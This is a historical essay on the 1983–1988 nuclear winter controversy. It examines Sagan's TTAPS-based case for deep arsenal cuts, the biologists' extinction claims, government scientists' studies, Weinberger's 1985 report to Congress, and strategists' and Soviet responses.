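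From 22 to 26 April 1983, scientists met privately in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to examine the results. Sagan (1983) put the attendance at almost 100 in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, his essay for the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*. Publicity began that month, when the organisers of a public conference planned for the autumn hired the public relations firm Porter Novelli. The firm's chairman later said the campaign cost $100,000, according to *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (Maccabee, 1985), a hostile critique by a physician who had led a civil-defence group. Powell (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* that the firm promoted the conference, recruited artists to picture a nuclear winter and helped set up a satellite link to Moscow.

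The public first read about nuclear winter on Sunday 30 October, in *Parade*, a magazine that came with newspapers across the United States. More than 10 million Americans received it, according to Smithsonian magazine, and Powell puts its readership at 80 million. In a box headed "Something you can do", *Parade* asked readers to write to President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and it offered to deliver the letters.

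The Washington conference opened the next day. Some 600 scientists and environmentalists attended, and four Soviet scientists said from Moscow that they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* also reported the first doubts from the weapons laboratories. Edward Teller called the projections "premature", and his associates at Livermore thought they might be two or three times too severe. On 20 November about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Science* published the TTAPS paper and a companion paper on biology on 23 December, and Sagan's essay appeared in that winter's *Foreign Affairs*. He thanked Teller, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, among others, for discussing or reviewing a draft.

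### The biologists and human extinction

TTAPS had calculated how nuclear war would change light, temperature and radiation, but not what would survive those changes. Forty biologists considered that question at the April meeting. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, and 19 co-authors, including Sagan, then wrote the companion paper.

Much of the biological case was based on the sensitivity of crops and tropical species to cold. Sagan reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a cooling of 12 to 15 °C would eliminate American wheat and corn even if farm technology and civil life remained intact. About two-thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator, where temperatures change little through the year, so a sudden cold spell would harm them most. In the sea, prolonged darkness could kill the microscopic plants on which fish ultimately depend.

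The biologists also worried about how these stresses would combine. In an example Sagan later gave, insects would multiply after the war because cold, darkness and radiation kill them less readily than the birds that eat them. The insects would then spread disease among people whose immune systems radiation had weakened. Nobody had tested such combinations even in an aquarium, so this part of the argument relied on what was known about each effect separately.

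The size of the separate effects was uncertain too. In 1983 Sagan cited an estimate that a cooling of 1 °C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. Two years later he told a medical conference that, according to newer studies, Canadian wheat and barley could take a cooling of two or three degrees with very little harm, but would fail altogether with one more degree (Sagan 1986, in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*). Crops were hardier in the newer studies than in the estimate he first cited, but still vulnerable to far less cooling than TTAPS had calculated.

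In the summary that Sagan quoted, the biologists wrote that there might eventually be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere. They thought almost any realistic nuclear exchange between the superpowers was likely to cause an extinction of species at least as severe as the one that ended the dinosaurs, and that in that event "the possibility of the extinction of *Homo sapiens* cannot be excluded." Sagan later called this "properly cautious" because they had not claimed that human extinction was guaranteed.

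The last clause is indeed cautious, since it assigns no probability to human extinction and would be true even if the probability were very small. The claim before it, that a mass extinction was likely in almost any realistic war, is much bolder. According to Maccabee, the biologists based their projections on a severe case, with a war of 10,000 megatons, unfavourable assumptions about the particles, and firestorms that carry 30 percent of the soot into the stratosphere. Such a case can show that extinction is hard to rule out, but not what is likely in most wars.

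The claim became less cautious as it reached wider audiences. Sagan called extinction "a real possibility" in his *Parade* article and "a real danger" in the conclusion of his *Foreign Affairs* essay. At the Washington conference, Ehrlich said there was "simply no question" that the long-term effects of a nuclear war of any size would be catastrophic. *Smithsonian* magazine later attributed the sentence about *Homo sapiens* to TTAPS, although Sagan had quoted it from the biologists.

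### The argument for deep cuts

Sagan's argument in *Foreign Affairs* has five premises:

1. A sufficiently large nuclear war would cause a climatic catastrophe that could destroy civilisation and perhaps the human species.
2. The threshold for this catastrophe is very roughly 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads.
3. The United States and the Soviet Union have about 18,000.
4. No policy or mechanical safeguard can guarantee that they will never use them, and a war that began small would probably grow.
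5. Arsenals below the threshold would still be enough for deterrence.

Sagan concluded that the nuclear powers should cut their strategic arsenals by more than 90 percent. He estimated that the American arsenal had passed the threshold for nuclear winter around 1953 and the Soviet arsenal around 1966. A proposal in Congress to retire old warheads as new ones entered service would not bring both arsenals back below the threshold until about 2020. Sagan thought this was too slow and preferred faster cuts that would reach that level by 2000.

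The fourth premise explains why he wanted cuts rather than better safeguards. Above the threshold, the survival of civilisation depends on every future leader, computer and chain of command in every nuclear power. Below it, Sagan argued, no combination of malfunction, miscalculation and "madness in high office" could cause a nuclear winter.

Sagan gave the first premise extra weight by counting future generations. If the population stayed the same and people lived for about 100 years, some 500 trillion people would be born over the next ten million years, his estimate of how long a successful species lasts. Extinction would prevent all of those births, whereas a war that killed hundreds of millions would leave most of them possible, so by this criterion extinction was about a million times worse. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction counts a thousand times more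 than the certain deaths of hundreds of millions. A reader who gives no weight to people not yet born would reject that multiplier, though the death of everyone alive would still be far worse than the toll in any earlier estimate.

### First strikes, targeting and missile defence

Sagan thought the new findings made a first strike irrational. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based strategic missiles and the United States about 1,050, and each side also had dozens of bases and command posts. With two or three aimed at each target, a convincing attack would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. That was near the climatic threshold or well above it, so an attacker might ruin its own country "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". Later writers called this self-assured destruction. Retaliation would make matters worse, since a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal aimed at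 cities would be enough to trigger the catastrophe by itself.

Sagan's argument works only on leaders who believe the science. He borrowed the strategist Herman Kahn's idea of a Doomsday Machine, a device that would destroy everyone if war came, and noted that such a machine is useless if the adversary has never heard of it. He expected the participation of Soviet and American scientists to make the danger known on both sides.

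Sagan's argument that a first strike would be national suicide also depends on which threshold applies. He put the threshold at a few hundred explosions over cities, where smoke does the damage, but at 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield surface bursts on missile silos, where most of the effect comes from dust. A first strike on silos and bases would be close to the second figure. In the TTAPS counterforce case, which included no fires, land cooled by only 5 to 10 °C. Sagan considered the absence of fires unrealistic, because many bases lie near towns or forests, and he thought such a war would probably wipe out American grain production. His argument therefore rested largely on fires that the counterforce calculation had left out.

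An attacker might also try to stay below the threshold and hope that the victim would not dare to retaliate and cross it. Sagan replied that neither superpower could destroy the other's forces with so few warheads, and that such an attack would leave a provoked enemy with most of its weapons. He conceded that the fixed forces of Britain, France or China were small enough to attack in this way. British and French submarines would probably still deter such an attack.

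Sagan next considered changing the targets or the weapons. A treaty could forbid targeting cities, but nobody could verify it, because a missile crew could restore the old coordinates an hour after the inspectors left. He saw some symbolic value in such a treaty. Banning warheads above 300 or 400 kilotons would protect the ozone layer but would not prevent fires.

Small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding were a harder case for Sagan. A one-kiloton burst two or three metres underground would dig a crater about 60 metres wide, enough to destroy a hardened silo if the missile was accurate to 35 metres. It would start few fires and raise little dust, and several thousand such explosions might not cause a nuclear winter. Sagan objected that this would make the warheads ideal for a first strike, since they would remove the climatic penalty for attacking. Both sides would also have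 old and new weapons together while they converted their arsenals. He would accept burrowing warheads only after the number of larger ones had fallen below the threshold.

Sagan argued that missile defence would let too many warheads through. President Reagan had proposed a large defensive system in March 1983, and Sagan considered it optimistic to estimate that 5 to 30 percent of attacking warheads would get past it. Five percent of 18,000 is 900, which is within his threshold range. The other side could also build more missiles to compensate, and interceptions close to the ground might themselves start fires. Shelters were not a solution either, because they would do nothing for countries outside the war.

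Sagan recognised that the theory might encourage dangerous behaviour. A nation might move its missiles into cities and forests so that any attack on them would cause a climatic catastrophe, or a small nuclear power might build 500 to 2,000 warheads to get the attention of the larger powers. He thought governments would probably reject such plans as too dangerous.

### Whether there is a threshold

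Sagan did not derive his range of 500 to 2,000 warheads in the essay, but its notes contain enough figures to reconstruct it roughly. He put the critical amount of smoke at about 100 Tg, released almost all at once. The first two columns below are Sagan's figures, and the last two are calculated from them by multiplication, using the TTAPS estimate of 50 square kilometres burned per 100-kiloton airburst.

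| What burns | Fuel burned | Share that becomes smoke | Smoke per burst | Bursts needed for 100 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centres, as in the 100-megaton city attack | 100 kg/m² | 3.3% | 0.17 Tg | About 600 |
| City centres, as in the baseline war | 100 kg/m² | 1.1% | 0.055 Tg | About 1,800 |
| Suburbs, as in the baseline war | 15 kg/m² | 3.6% | 0.027 Tg | About 3,700 |

The two rows for city centres happen to cover nearly all of Sagan's range. They differ only in the share of the fuel that becomes smoke, which nobody had measured in a burning city. Suburbs need about six times as many bursts as the first row, and isolated silos might produce hardly any smoke. The result also depends on the season. Sagan noted that a war just before the harvest would be worse for food supplies than one just after it.

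There may still be some kind of threshold for smoke. The National Academies panel that reported in December 1984 estimated that cooling weakens quickly below about 40 to 50 Tg of smoke, well under Sagan's threshold of 100 Tg. But an amount of smoke can't be converted into a single number of warheads, because the smoke produced per warhead varies.

Sagan acknowledged much of this. His chart showed the threshold as a shaded band instead of a line, and he warned that the band's edges were more uncertain than they looked and depended on targeting. He advised governments to assume a threshold below the band's low end. The public version was simpler. He told *Parade*'s readers that the threshold was "very low", and *Time* reported a limit of 1,000 warheads, the most the world could "conceivably survive".

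Even if the threshold is uncertain, it is reasonable to want arsenals far below 18,000 warheads, but it is harder to say how far below. Sagan wrote that "something like a thousand warheads" was comparable to the forces that governments had called a sufficient deterrent in the 1950s and 1960s, but a thousand is within the range he considered dangerous. A small force also deters mainly by threatening cities, which produce the most smoke per warhead. Sagan thought considerably smaller forces would probably suffice, and he wanted limits on explosive yield as the numbers fell, to reduce the burning of cities. The second and fifth premises are compatible only if a few hundred warheads can deter a nuclear attack, which cannot be determined from atmospheric science.

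### Acting before the science was settled

Sagan opened his *Foreign Affairs* essay by accepting that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. He later argued that in so serious a matter it is wise to consider the worst, especially when its probability is "not extremely small". The two statements are compatible if the first is about what to believe and the second about what to prepare for. But the second still requires an estimate of the probability, which neither TTAPS nor the biologists had made.

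Sagan argued that past surprises were a reason to expect the worst. Scientists had underestimated fallout and overlooked both ozone damage and smoke. In *Parade* he asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more conservative to assume that the results would be better or worse than calculated. The record is less one-sided than he suggested, since the danger to ozone had looked smaller in 1979 than in 1975.

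By 1985 some critics, including Teller, argued that policy should ignore nuclear winter while it remained so uncertain. Sagan answered with a comparison to Russian roulette that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had used before Congress that March. A revolver has six chambers and an unknown number of cartridges, probably more than zero. Not knowing whether one chamber was loaded or five would hardly reassure someone about to fire it at his own head. Sagan added that military planners routinely prepared for the worst the Soviet Union could do, and that people who approved of this still wanted to assume the best about the climate.

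The comparison is a good reply to anyone who treats uncertainty as a reason to ignore the danger, but it is less helpful in choosing a policy. Putting down a revolver has no downside, whereas supporters of large arsenals believed that deep cuts would weaken deterrence and make war more likely. The expected harm from nuclear war is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do, so a cut that halved the damage but tripled the probability would increase the expected harm. Worst-case planning does not settle the question either, because disarmament has its own worst case, in which the other side hides weapons.

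Sagan meant his estimate of the stakes to overcome such objections. If a large war might end the species and a small one could not, cutting the arsenals would be worthwhile even if it substantially increased the chance of war. If the worst outcome is a famine that humanity survives, the comparison is much closer and could depend on judgements about deterrence. The argument for deep cuts therefore depended heavily on the cautious sentence about *Homo sapiens*.

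### Publicity before publication

The public heard Sagan's conclusions 54 days before *Science* printed the calculations, and the early publicity succeeded in drawing attention. Porter Novelli's chairman recalled that the American invasion of Grenada, five days before the *Parade* article, had at first seemed likely to compete for coverage. Restrictions on covering the invasion then left reporters short of news, and they turned to the conference. Randall Kehler, who coordinated the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, told Time that nobody could dismiss the study as activists' rhetoric. Sagan went on to debate nuclear winter before Congress in 1984 and to discuss it with Pope John Paul II.

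It is less clear that the campaign changed how people felt about nuclear war. Powell examined surveys showing that the public's sense that war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the *Parade* article appeared. The surveys do not show a large new rise in fear, though they cannot isolate the article's effect because *The Day After* aired three weeks later. Powell suggests that unemployment and the economy shaped how people responded to such warnings.

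Maccabee objected that a publicity campaign paid for before a study was in print was "very unusual" and damaging to honest inquiry. For nearly eight weeks, most scientists outside the group's circle could not check the assumptions behind the newspaper reports. Maccabee went too far in claiming that Sagan and Ehrlich had never told the public how much their results depended on burning cities, since Sagan had told *Parade*'s readers that the 100-megaton war consisted only of airbursts over cities.

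Sagan defended himself by arguing that other scientists had reviewed the results before he publicised them. He wrote in *Parade* that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinised the results, and in *Foreign Affairs* that half a dozen further calculations had confirmed them. The April meeting had taken place six months before the *Parade* article, and *Science* had accepted the paper. He also thought the public had to face the subject. He argued that people put nuclear war out of their minds, and that policymakers had an extra motive to do so because the findings might seem a rebuke for their part in the arms race.

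The work had been reviewed beforehand, contrary to the charge that nobody had checked it, but that review does not justify the degree of agreement Sagan announced. He told *Parade*'s readers that the group might have left out something important and that the true effects might be more modest. But he also described the remaining disputes as "points of detail", even though the amount of smoke was in doubt. He cited a fall in temperature to −25 °C, even for a summer war, without the ocean correction that TTAPS had supplied. In *Foreign Affairs* he mentioned that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30 percent, then set this aside "to provide a small margin of safety". He also set aside effects that could make the cold last longer.

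Sagan also wrote in 1983 that a National Academy of Sciences panel had come to similar conclusions, a year before the panel's report came out. After it was published, he again presented it as an endorsement. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the panel, replied in the *New York Times* that the report had emphasised "very large uncertainties" in all such calculations.

Scouras and colleagues say interest in nuclear winter later faded partly because science had been mixed with politics, though they put the end of the Cold War first. The campaign also tied the theory to Sagan. According to Smithsonian magazine, the public came to associate nuclear winter with him alone, so people's feelings about him affected how they judged calculations that others had mostly made.

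## How strategists and governments answered, 1983 to 1988

Eleven weeks before Sagan's *Parade* article, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory finished their own study of nuclear war and the atmosphere. In *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983) found that a war of about 5,300 megatons could cut visible light at the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool continental land by up to 30 °C. They knew the TTAPS group's unpublished work and thought their own results broadly agreed with it.

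Other government scientists who studied the question over the next five years also took the danger seriously, while stressing how little they knew. The officials in charge of nuclear strategy accepted that a nuclear winter was possible but did not change their strategy.

### What government scientists found

The 30 °C figure was the top of Livermore's range and matched what TTAPS had calculated for a single column of air. Livermore also ran a two-dimensional model, which roughly tracked the smoke's spread north and south. In that model, land in the Northern Hemisphere cooled by an average of 5 to 10 °C within 10 to 15 days. The group thought the middle of the continents might cool several times as much. Teller's associates at Livermore may have had such results in mind when they told reporters that autumn that the TTAPS projections might be too severe.

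The Livermore group also went through the smoke estimate factor by factor. It thought buildings might need 50 percent more heat to catch fire than TTAPS had assumed in its draft, cities might hold half as much fuel, and the share of fuel turning into smoke might be as little as a tenth of the draft's figure. On the other hand, more of the fuel might burn and rain might remove less of the smoke. The group settled on 150 Tg from cities and 58 Tg from forests. The total of 208 Tg is close to the 225 Tg in the published TTAPS baseline, but the two estimates were not independent, because Livermore had started from the TTAPS draft and adjusted it. The group warned that its total could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. A tenth of 208 Tg is about 21 Tg, well under the 40 to 50 Tg below which the cooling weakens quickly.

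Livermore's study covered fallout and ozone as well as smoke. It put the average radiation dose from fallout across the Northern Hemisphere at 20 rem, five to ten times the estimate in the Academy's 1975 report. It also predicted serious ozone loss, a problem that had almost vanished in Crutzen and Birks's calculation for *Ambio*. In Livermore's scenario, weapons of half a megaton or more accounted for 4,700 of the 5,300 megatons, and the hemisphere lost about a third of its ozone within four months.

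The report's cover barred anyone from distributing it outside the Livermore laboratory or citing it. The Energy Department eventually released it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). Michael MacCracken, one of the project's leaders, nevertheless presented preliminary estimates at a seminar in Sicily later in August 1983. He said a summer war could bring dark, "near winter-like conditions" to the middle latitudes. Muench, Banta and colleagues quote his summary at length in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (1988).

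In early 1984 the Air Force's weapons laboratory asked the Air Force Geophysics Laboratory, where Muench and colleagues worked, to judge the TTAPS hypothesis. That March the group visited Los Alamos, Livermore, NASA Ames and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. They reported that scientists seemed unanimous in thinking the TTAPS researchers had been "very responsible", and that the researchers had chosen middle values where data were missing. The Air Force group then tested one of the weakest parts of the TTAPS calculation, the share of smoke that rain would wash out of a fire's own cloud. It ran five three-dimensional simulations of thunderclouds over a burning city, and in most of them rain immediately removed less than 5 percent of the smoke. No one had measurements from a real city to check the simulations against, but the results did not support the hope that black rain would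 solve the problem. By 1988 the group concluded that a given amount of soot would cool the surface less than the first studies had indicated. It was also more certain that a war would harm people far from the fighting and complicate military operations.

The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for weapons effects, held a similar view. In *Global Effects of Nuclear War*, a set of briefing slides that the National Security Archive dates to February 1984, the agency's Peter Lunn listed both "very large uncertainties in critical parameters" and "serious potential for severe consequences". A diagram labelled the cooling "atmospheric trauma". The agency's budget for that year included $70,000 for the Palomar Corporation to study what nuclear winter meant for policy, and $200,000 for Science Applications to study the Soviet view of it. Whatever officials thought of Sagan's campaign, the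 Pentagon was prepared to hire the institutions behind the TTAPS paper, since the agency's list of planned and potential participants included NASA Ames and R&D Associates, Turco's employer.

### Weinberger's report to Congress

Congress ordered the Defense Department to review the science and explain what it meant for American strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, replied in March 1985 with a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*. He agreed that smoke and dust from a major war could lower temperatures, at least in the northern middle latitudes, but did not think anyone could say by how much or for how long, "even in gross terms".

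Weinberger cited a Pentagon advisory group that saw months of freezing temperatures and no lasting effect on climate as equally open possibilities. He called this consistent with the National Academies panel's December 1984 report, but the panel gave more weight to the danger. It found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, unless one or more of the uncertain factors lay near the mild end of its range or scientists had overlooked something that would lessen them.

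The most specific evidence in Weinberger's report was a new estimate of smoke from wildfires. Richard Small and his colleague B. W. Bush had examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, using typical weather for each month and the vegetation around each target. They estimated that fires there would produce less smoke than the comparable TTAPS fires, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. This was a serious objection to the TTAPS wildfire estimate, but wildfires supplied only about 80 of the 225 Tg of smoke in the published baseline. Dividing that part by 30 would still leave almost 150 Tg, most of it from cities.

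Weinberger concluded that deterrence, arms control and missile defence "remain fundamentally sound" as the basis of American policy, and that the possibility of a nuclear winter made them more urgent. His argument about deterrence depended on American targeting. Studies that assumed attacks on cities would "completely distort" the subject, he wrote, because "our strategy consciously does not target population". The United States had also been building more accurate, less powerful weapons. Over about twenty years it had cut the number of its warheads by some 30 percent and their total yield to little more than a quarter of its earlier level.

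Neither point shows that an American attack would leave cities unburned. Weinberger also wrote that deterrence required the United States to threaten the military, political and economic assets that Soviet leaders valued most, and many of those were in cities. An attacker can burn a city while aiming at a factory or a ministry in it. Total yield is also a poor guide to the climatic effects, as the 100-megaton city attack in the TTAPS paper had shown.

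Weinberger used the same reasoning to defend new weapons. He argued that better command and communication systems would survive an attack, so a president would feel less pressure to fire everything at once. He also argued that a freeze on new weapons would keep older, more destructive ones in service. He expected missile defence to help most, and wrote that even a single layer might do more to limit the atmospheric effects than any arms reductions the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

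He acknowledged that near-term arms cuts would do little to reduce the climatic danger. The administration had proposed limiting each side to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, a cut of about a third. That would have left 10,000 between them, five times the top of Sagan's threshold range. Sagan saw this as a reason to cut much further, while Weinberger saw it as a reason to rely on deterrence and defences. Weinberger also argued that large cuts by the United States alone would raise the risk of attack.

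He did consider measures specifically to limit the effect on the climate, such as warheads that penetrate the ground before exploding, but thought it too early to choose among them. Exploding a bomb nearer the ground, for example, would light fires over a smaller area but might produce enough extra fallout to outweigh the benefit. The government's civil defence agency also decided to wait, telling Weinberger that changing its plans would be impractical until scientists knew more.

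### Sagan, Perle and the question of food

On 14 March 1985 two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on the report. Sagan said that if a graduate student had handed it in, he would have given it a D, or perhaps a C minus if he were in a good mood. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defence responsible for nuclear policy, answered that he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan, only "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement" that did not deserve even an F. The Los Angeles Times reported the exchange in *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*.

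Perle and Sagan disagreed about which risk a government could control. Perle argued that the best assurance against a nuclear winter was "an effective deterrent force", which would make war less likely. Sagan doubted that any force could prevent war indefinitely, so he wanted to limit the damage. Perle's approach offered no protection if deterrence failed, but Sagan's might make that failure more likely. Sagan also attacked missile defence, calling it a "Maginot Line in the sky" after the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940.

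Sagan's stronger complaint to the subcommittees was that Weinberger's report had failed to examine food production, plants and animals, or society at large. Food mattered more to most of the world's people than the exact temperature. The law had asked for a review of the environmental and biological consequences of nuclear war, including the implications for policy, but Weinberger covered only the atmosphere and climate, on the ground that nobody could yet draw "competent conclusions" about living things.

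The government did commission a review of the food question, though it took until 1988. An international scientific committee, SCOPE, had concluded in 1985 that a 6,000-megaton war would destroy nearly all farm production in the Northern Hemisphere in the first growing season. The White House science office and the Department of Agriculture asked a panel of agricultural scientists to check that conclusion. The panel simulated maize and soybean crops under various combinations of cold and darkness, using models that had not been available to SCOPE. It described this work in the Committee on Interagency Radiation Research and Policy Coordination's *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1988).

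The panel agreed with SCOPE that even a brief cooling of 5 to 15 °C could destroy crops in the northern middle latitudes or severely reduce the harvest. Cold is especially harmful while plants are flowering and forming seed, and even a milder, prolonged cooling delays ripening, which leaves the crop exposed to autumn frosts. The panel acknowledged that it had run its crop models well outside the conditions they had been tested in. But 5 °C was at the low end of Livermore's estimate of average cooling over land, so farming could fail without the deep freeze that TTAPS had described.

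The panel also concluded that farm production in countries at war might fall almost to zero even without a change in climate, because the bombs would destroy much of the fuel, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, transport and markets that modern farming needs. It therefore thought SCOPE's worst case might be a "gross underestimation" of the harm to people. William Graham, the president's science adviser, was more guarded in his covering letter, writing that the panel had found SCOPE's method sound but that this did not mean anyone had endorsed its conclusions. Four months earlier, however, the panel's chairman, William Tallent, had written that his colleagues were "in general agreement" with the conclusion about crops.

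The panel's result makes nuclear winter less important for the United States and the Soviet Union, where farming would collapse anyway, but not for countries that no bomb would hit. *Nuclear Winter: Implications for Civil Defense*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, noted that both superpowers kept at least a year's food in reserve and identified the main danger as hunger in countries without reserves. Resources' *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter* singled out China and India, whose governments might have imagined that a nuclear war would ruin only the industrial countries. Sagan made much the same point at a National Academy symposium in 1985. Weinberger's report barely covered these countries because its subject was what nuclear winter meant for American policy.

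### Smaller weapons and smaller attacks

Strategists outside the government said more than Weinberger about what would follow if Sagan's science was right. Albert Wohlstetter, the best known of them, had argued for years that the United States should stop threatening cities and build weapons accurate enough to destroy only military targets. Crisis Magazine's *The New Nuclear Debates* calls his June 1983 essay in *Commentary* the programme of this school. He applied the argument to nuclear winter in *Between an Unfree World and None*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 1985. If burning an enemy's cities could ruin the attacker too, he reasoned, threats to burn them were even less believable than before. To him, this made precise weapons, some of them non-nuclear, more attractive than a small arsenal aimed at cities.

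The physics supports part of this argument. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so a missile with half the average miss can destroy the same target with about one-eighth of the yield. The area that the bomb's heat can set alight is roughly proportional to yield, so it also falls to about one-eighth.

Sagan had already objected in his *Foreign Affairs* essay that accurate warheads that started few fires would make a first strike more tempting. He is persuasive about first strikes, but his objection does not solve the problem that the small arsenal he proposed would probably be aimed at cities.

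Accurate weapons would also prevent a nuclear winter only if both sides kept their attacks limited once a war had begun. Palomar, a Pentagon contractor, doubted that this would be easy in its 73-page policy study, delivered to the Defense Nuclear Agency in the summer of 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, the study found that smoke and dust high in the air could blind the optical sensors needed for missile defence. They could also prevent commanders from seeing what had been hit, which would "complicate attempts to control escalation and to terminate a nuclear war". Weinberger had offered both controlled escalation and missile defence as protection against nuclear winter, but Palomar's findings suggest that smoke could weaken both during a war.

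Palomar also thought that fear of a nuclear winter might change how an attacker chose its targets. Destroying an opponent's missiles takes thousands of warheads, while killing its leaders and wrecking its command posts takes far fewer and would raise less smoke and dust. A nation that believed in a climatic threshold might therefore prefer a "decapitating attack" that stayed below it, so Palomar suggested that command centres might need better protection.

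Sagan argued that an attack kept below the threshold would leave the enemy provoked and still heavily armed. This argument is strong against a small strike on missiles but weaker against a strike on the leadership, which would leave the weapons intact but aim to prevent anyone from ordering their use. The attacker would still risk a surviving officer firing them, which could bring both ordinary retaliation and a nuclear winter.

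Nuclear winter could also weaken threats that the United States considered essential, including its promise to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Western Europe, even against a conventional invasion. In the RAND paper *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, Gertler (1985) pointed out that fear of climatic effects would discourage American leaders from using nuclear weapons in Europe and give the allies another reason to doubt the promise. An article in The Harvard Crimson accepted Sagan's claim that a large attack would be suicide, concluded that America could no longer credibly protect Europe with its long-range weapons, and proposed relying on small battlefield weapons instead. Sagan had used self-assured destruction to argue against a first strike by either side, and the same logic undermined the American promise to strike first on an ally's behalf.

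Palomar raised a similar doubt about limited nuclear attacks in general. If they could cause a severe nuclear winter, the threat to make them "may not remain credible", even if no bomb fell on the United States. If only an enormous war could cause a nuclear winter, however, it made little difference to Palomar's planners, because such a war would already have destroyed both countries. Almost every strategic conclusion thus depended on the threshold for a nuclear winter, and Sagan's range of 500 to 2,000 warheads was based on smoke estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

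### What Soviet leaders believed

Weinberger rejected the suggestion that the danger of nuclear winter would by itself restrain Moscow and so allow the United States to relax its own deterrent. He wrote that Americans could not be confident that Soviet leaders expected a catastrophe from every kind of attack, and could not know before a crisis how such a belief would affect Soviet behaviour.

According to Scouras and colleagues, Soviet officials publicly maintained that science had adequately proved nuclear winter and that it would be disastrous for all humankind. Soviet spokesmen cited nuclear winter to argue that even the limited nuclear war discussed by American strategists would be devastating. They could point to work by Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, who had used a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere to simulate the climate after a nuclear war. At the 1983 Washington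 conference, Soviet scientists had said that they had independently reached the same conclusions as TTAPS.

Weinberger denied that they had. He wrote that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had taken their smoke estimates from the worst cases in other people's studies and put them into an obsolete model borrowed from the United States. He also complained that Soviet scientists had repeatedly ignored an American request for data on large fires and on Soviet nuclear tests before 1963. He accused them of making exaggerated public claims that they qualified in private, and he suspected that the collaboration gave them access to American scientists and supercomputer methods.

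He was right that borrowed smoke estimates could not confirm how much smoke a war would make. But the Soviet model could still simulate what would happen to a given quantity of smoke in an atmosphere with winds, continents and oceans, features the TTAPS model could not represent. Weinberger himself had called the missing oceans a "critical deficiency" of the TTAPS calculation. The Soviet model's American origin had little bearing on whether its results were sound. Livermore had also borrowed from TTAPS for its smoke estimates.

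American intelligence analysts were more careful than Weinberger about Soviet beliefs. A CIA assessment of December 1984 drew on foreign scientists, diplomats and press reports, and on interviews with a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* reproduces its statement of scope. The analysts thought they understood Soviet research relatively well and knew what Soviet leaders said in public, but wrote that the leaders' "private, personal perceptions" were "not known". They also listed possible signs that Moscow was becoming worried, and took no position on whether the science was correct.

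Three months later Weinberger wrote that there was no evidence the Soviets regarded nuclear winter as more than "an opportunity for propaganda", though he conceded that they might be hiding any deeper concern. Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union at Science Applications, made a similar case to the Senate in October 1985. Scouras and colleagues quote him as saying that Soviet sources concluded only that the world must prevent nuclear war and that the United States should therefore accept Soviet arms-control proposals. He found no public sign that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet strategy or civil defence.

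Gouré's testimony is good evidence of how Moscow used nuclear winter in public, but it does little to show that Soviet leaders disbelieved in it, because a government can exploit a danger that it also fears. The lack of change in Soviet strategy does not prove much either. Weinberger accepted that nuclear winter was possible without changing American strategy, and Soviet leaders could have done the same.

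At the House hearing, Sagan proposed a joint American and Soviet research team to settle the matter. If both sides had helped to produce the result, neither could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. Perle refused, saying that Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings. Congress sided with Sagan, and its foreign relations act for 1986 and 1987 required the government to hold talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies of the consequences of nuclear war. Such studies could have shown that scientists in both countries agreed, but not what a Soviet leader would believe during a crisis.

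### Whether nuclear winter changed policy

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader three days before Sagan and Perle testified. By 1991 he had signed two treaties reducing nuclear arms, and some scientists who had worked on nuclear winter later claimed part of the credit. Gorbachev gave their claim some support in an interview published by *Salon* in 2000. He told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be to life on Earth, and that knowing this had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

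Ronald Reagan had also heard of nuclear winter. In February 1985 he told the *New York Times* that reputable scientists were warning that a nuclear war might have no victor, and recalled volcanic eruptions that had changed the weather so much that snow fell in July. But Reagan had called for missile defence and spoken of ridding the world of nuclear weapons before TTAPS published anything. According to Scouras and colleagues, he used nuclear winter to justify the missile defence programme he already wanted.

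Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the decisions to cut arsenals, and called it particularly speculative to say that it was a major factor in ending the Cold War. They did not search for classified studies, so there may have been an influence that nobody has documented. Gorbachev's statement deserves some weight because he made the decisions, but he was speaking at least nine years later and did not say which ones would have been different without the climate models. He had other strong reasons to want to end the arms race, including a failing economy and, from 1986, the Chernobyl reactor disaster. Minutes or negotiating instructions from the 1980s showing that nuclear winter changed a particular decision would be much better evidence.

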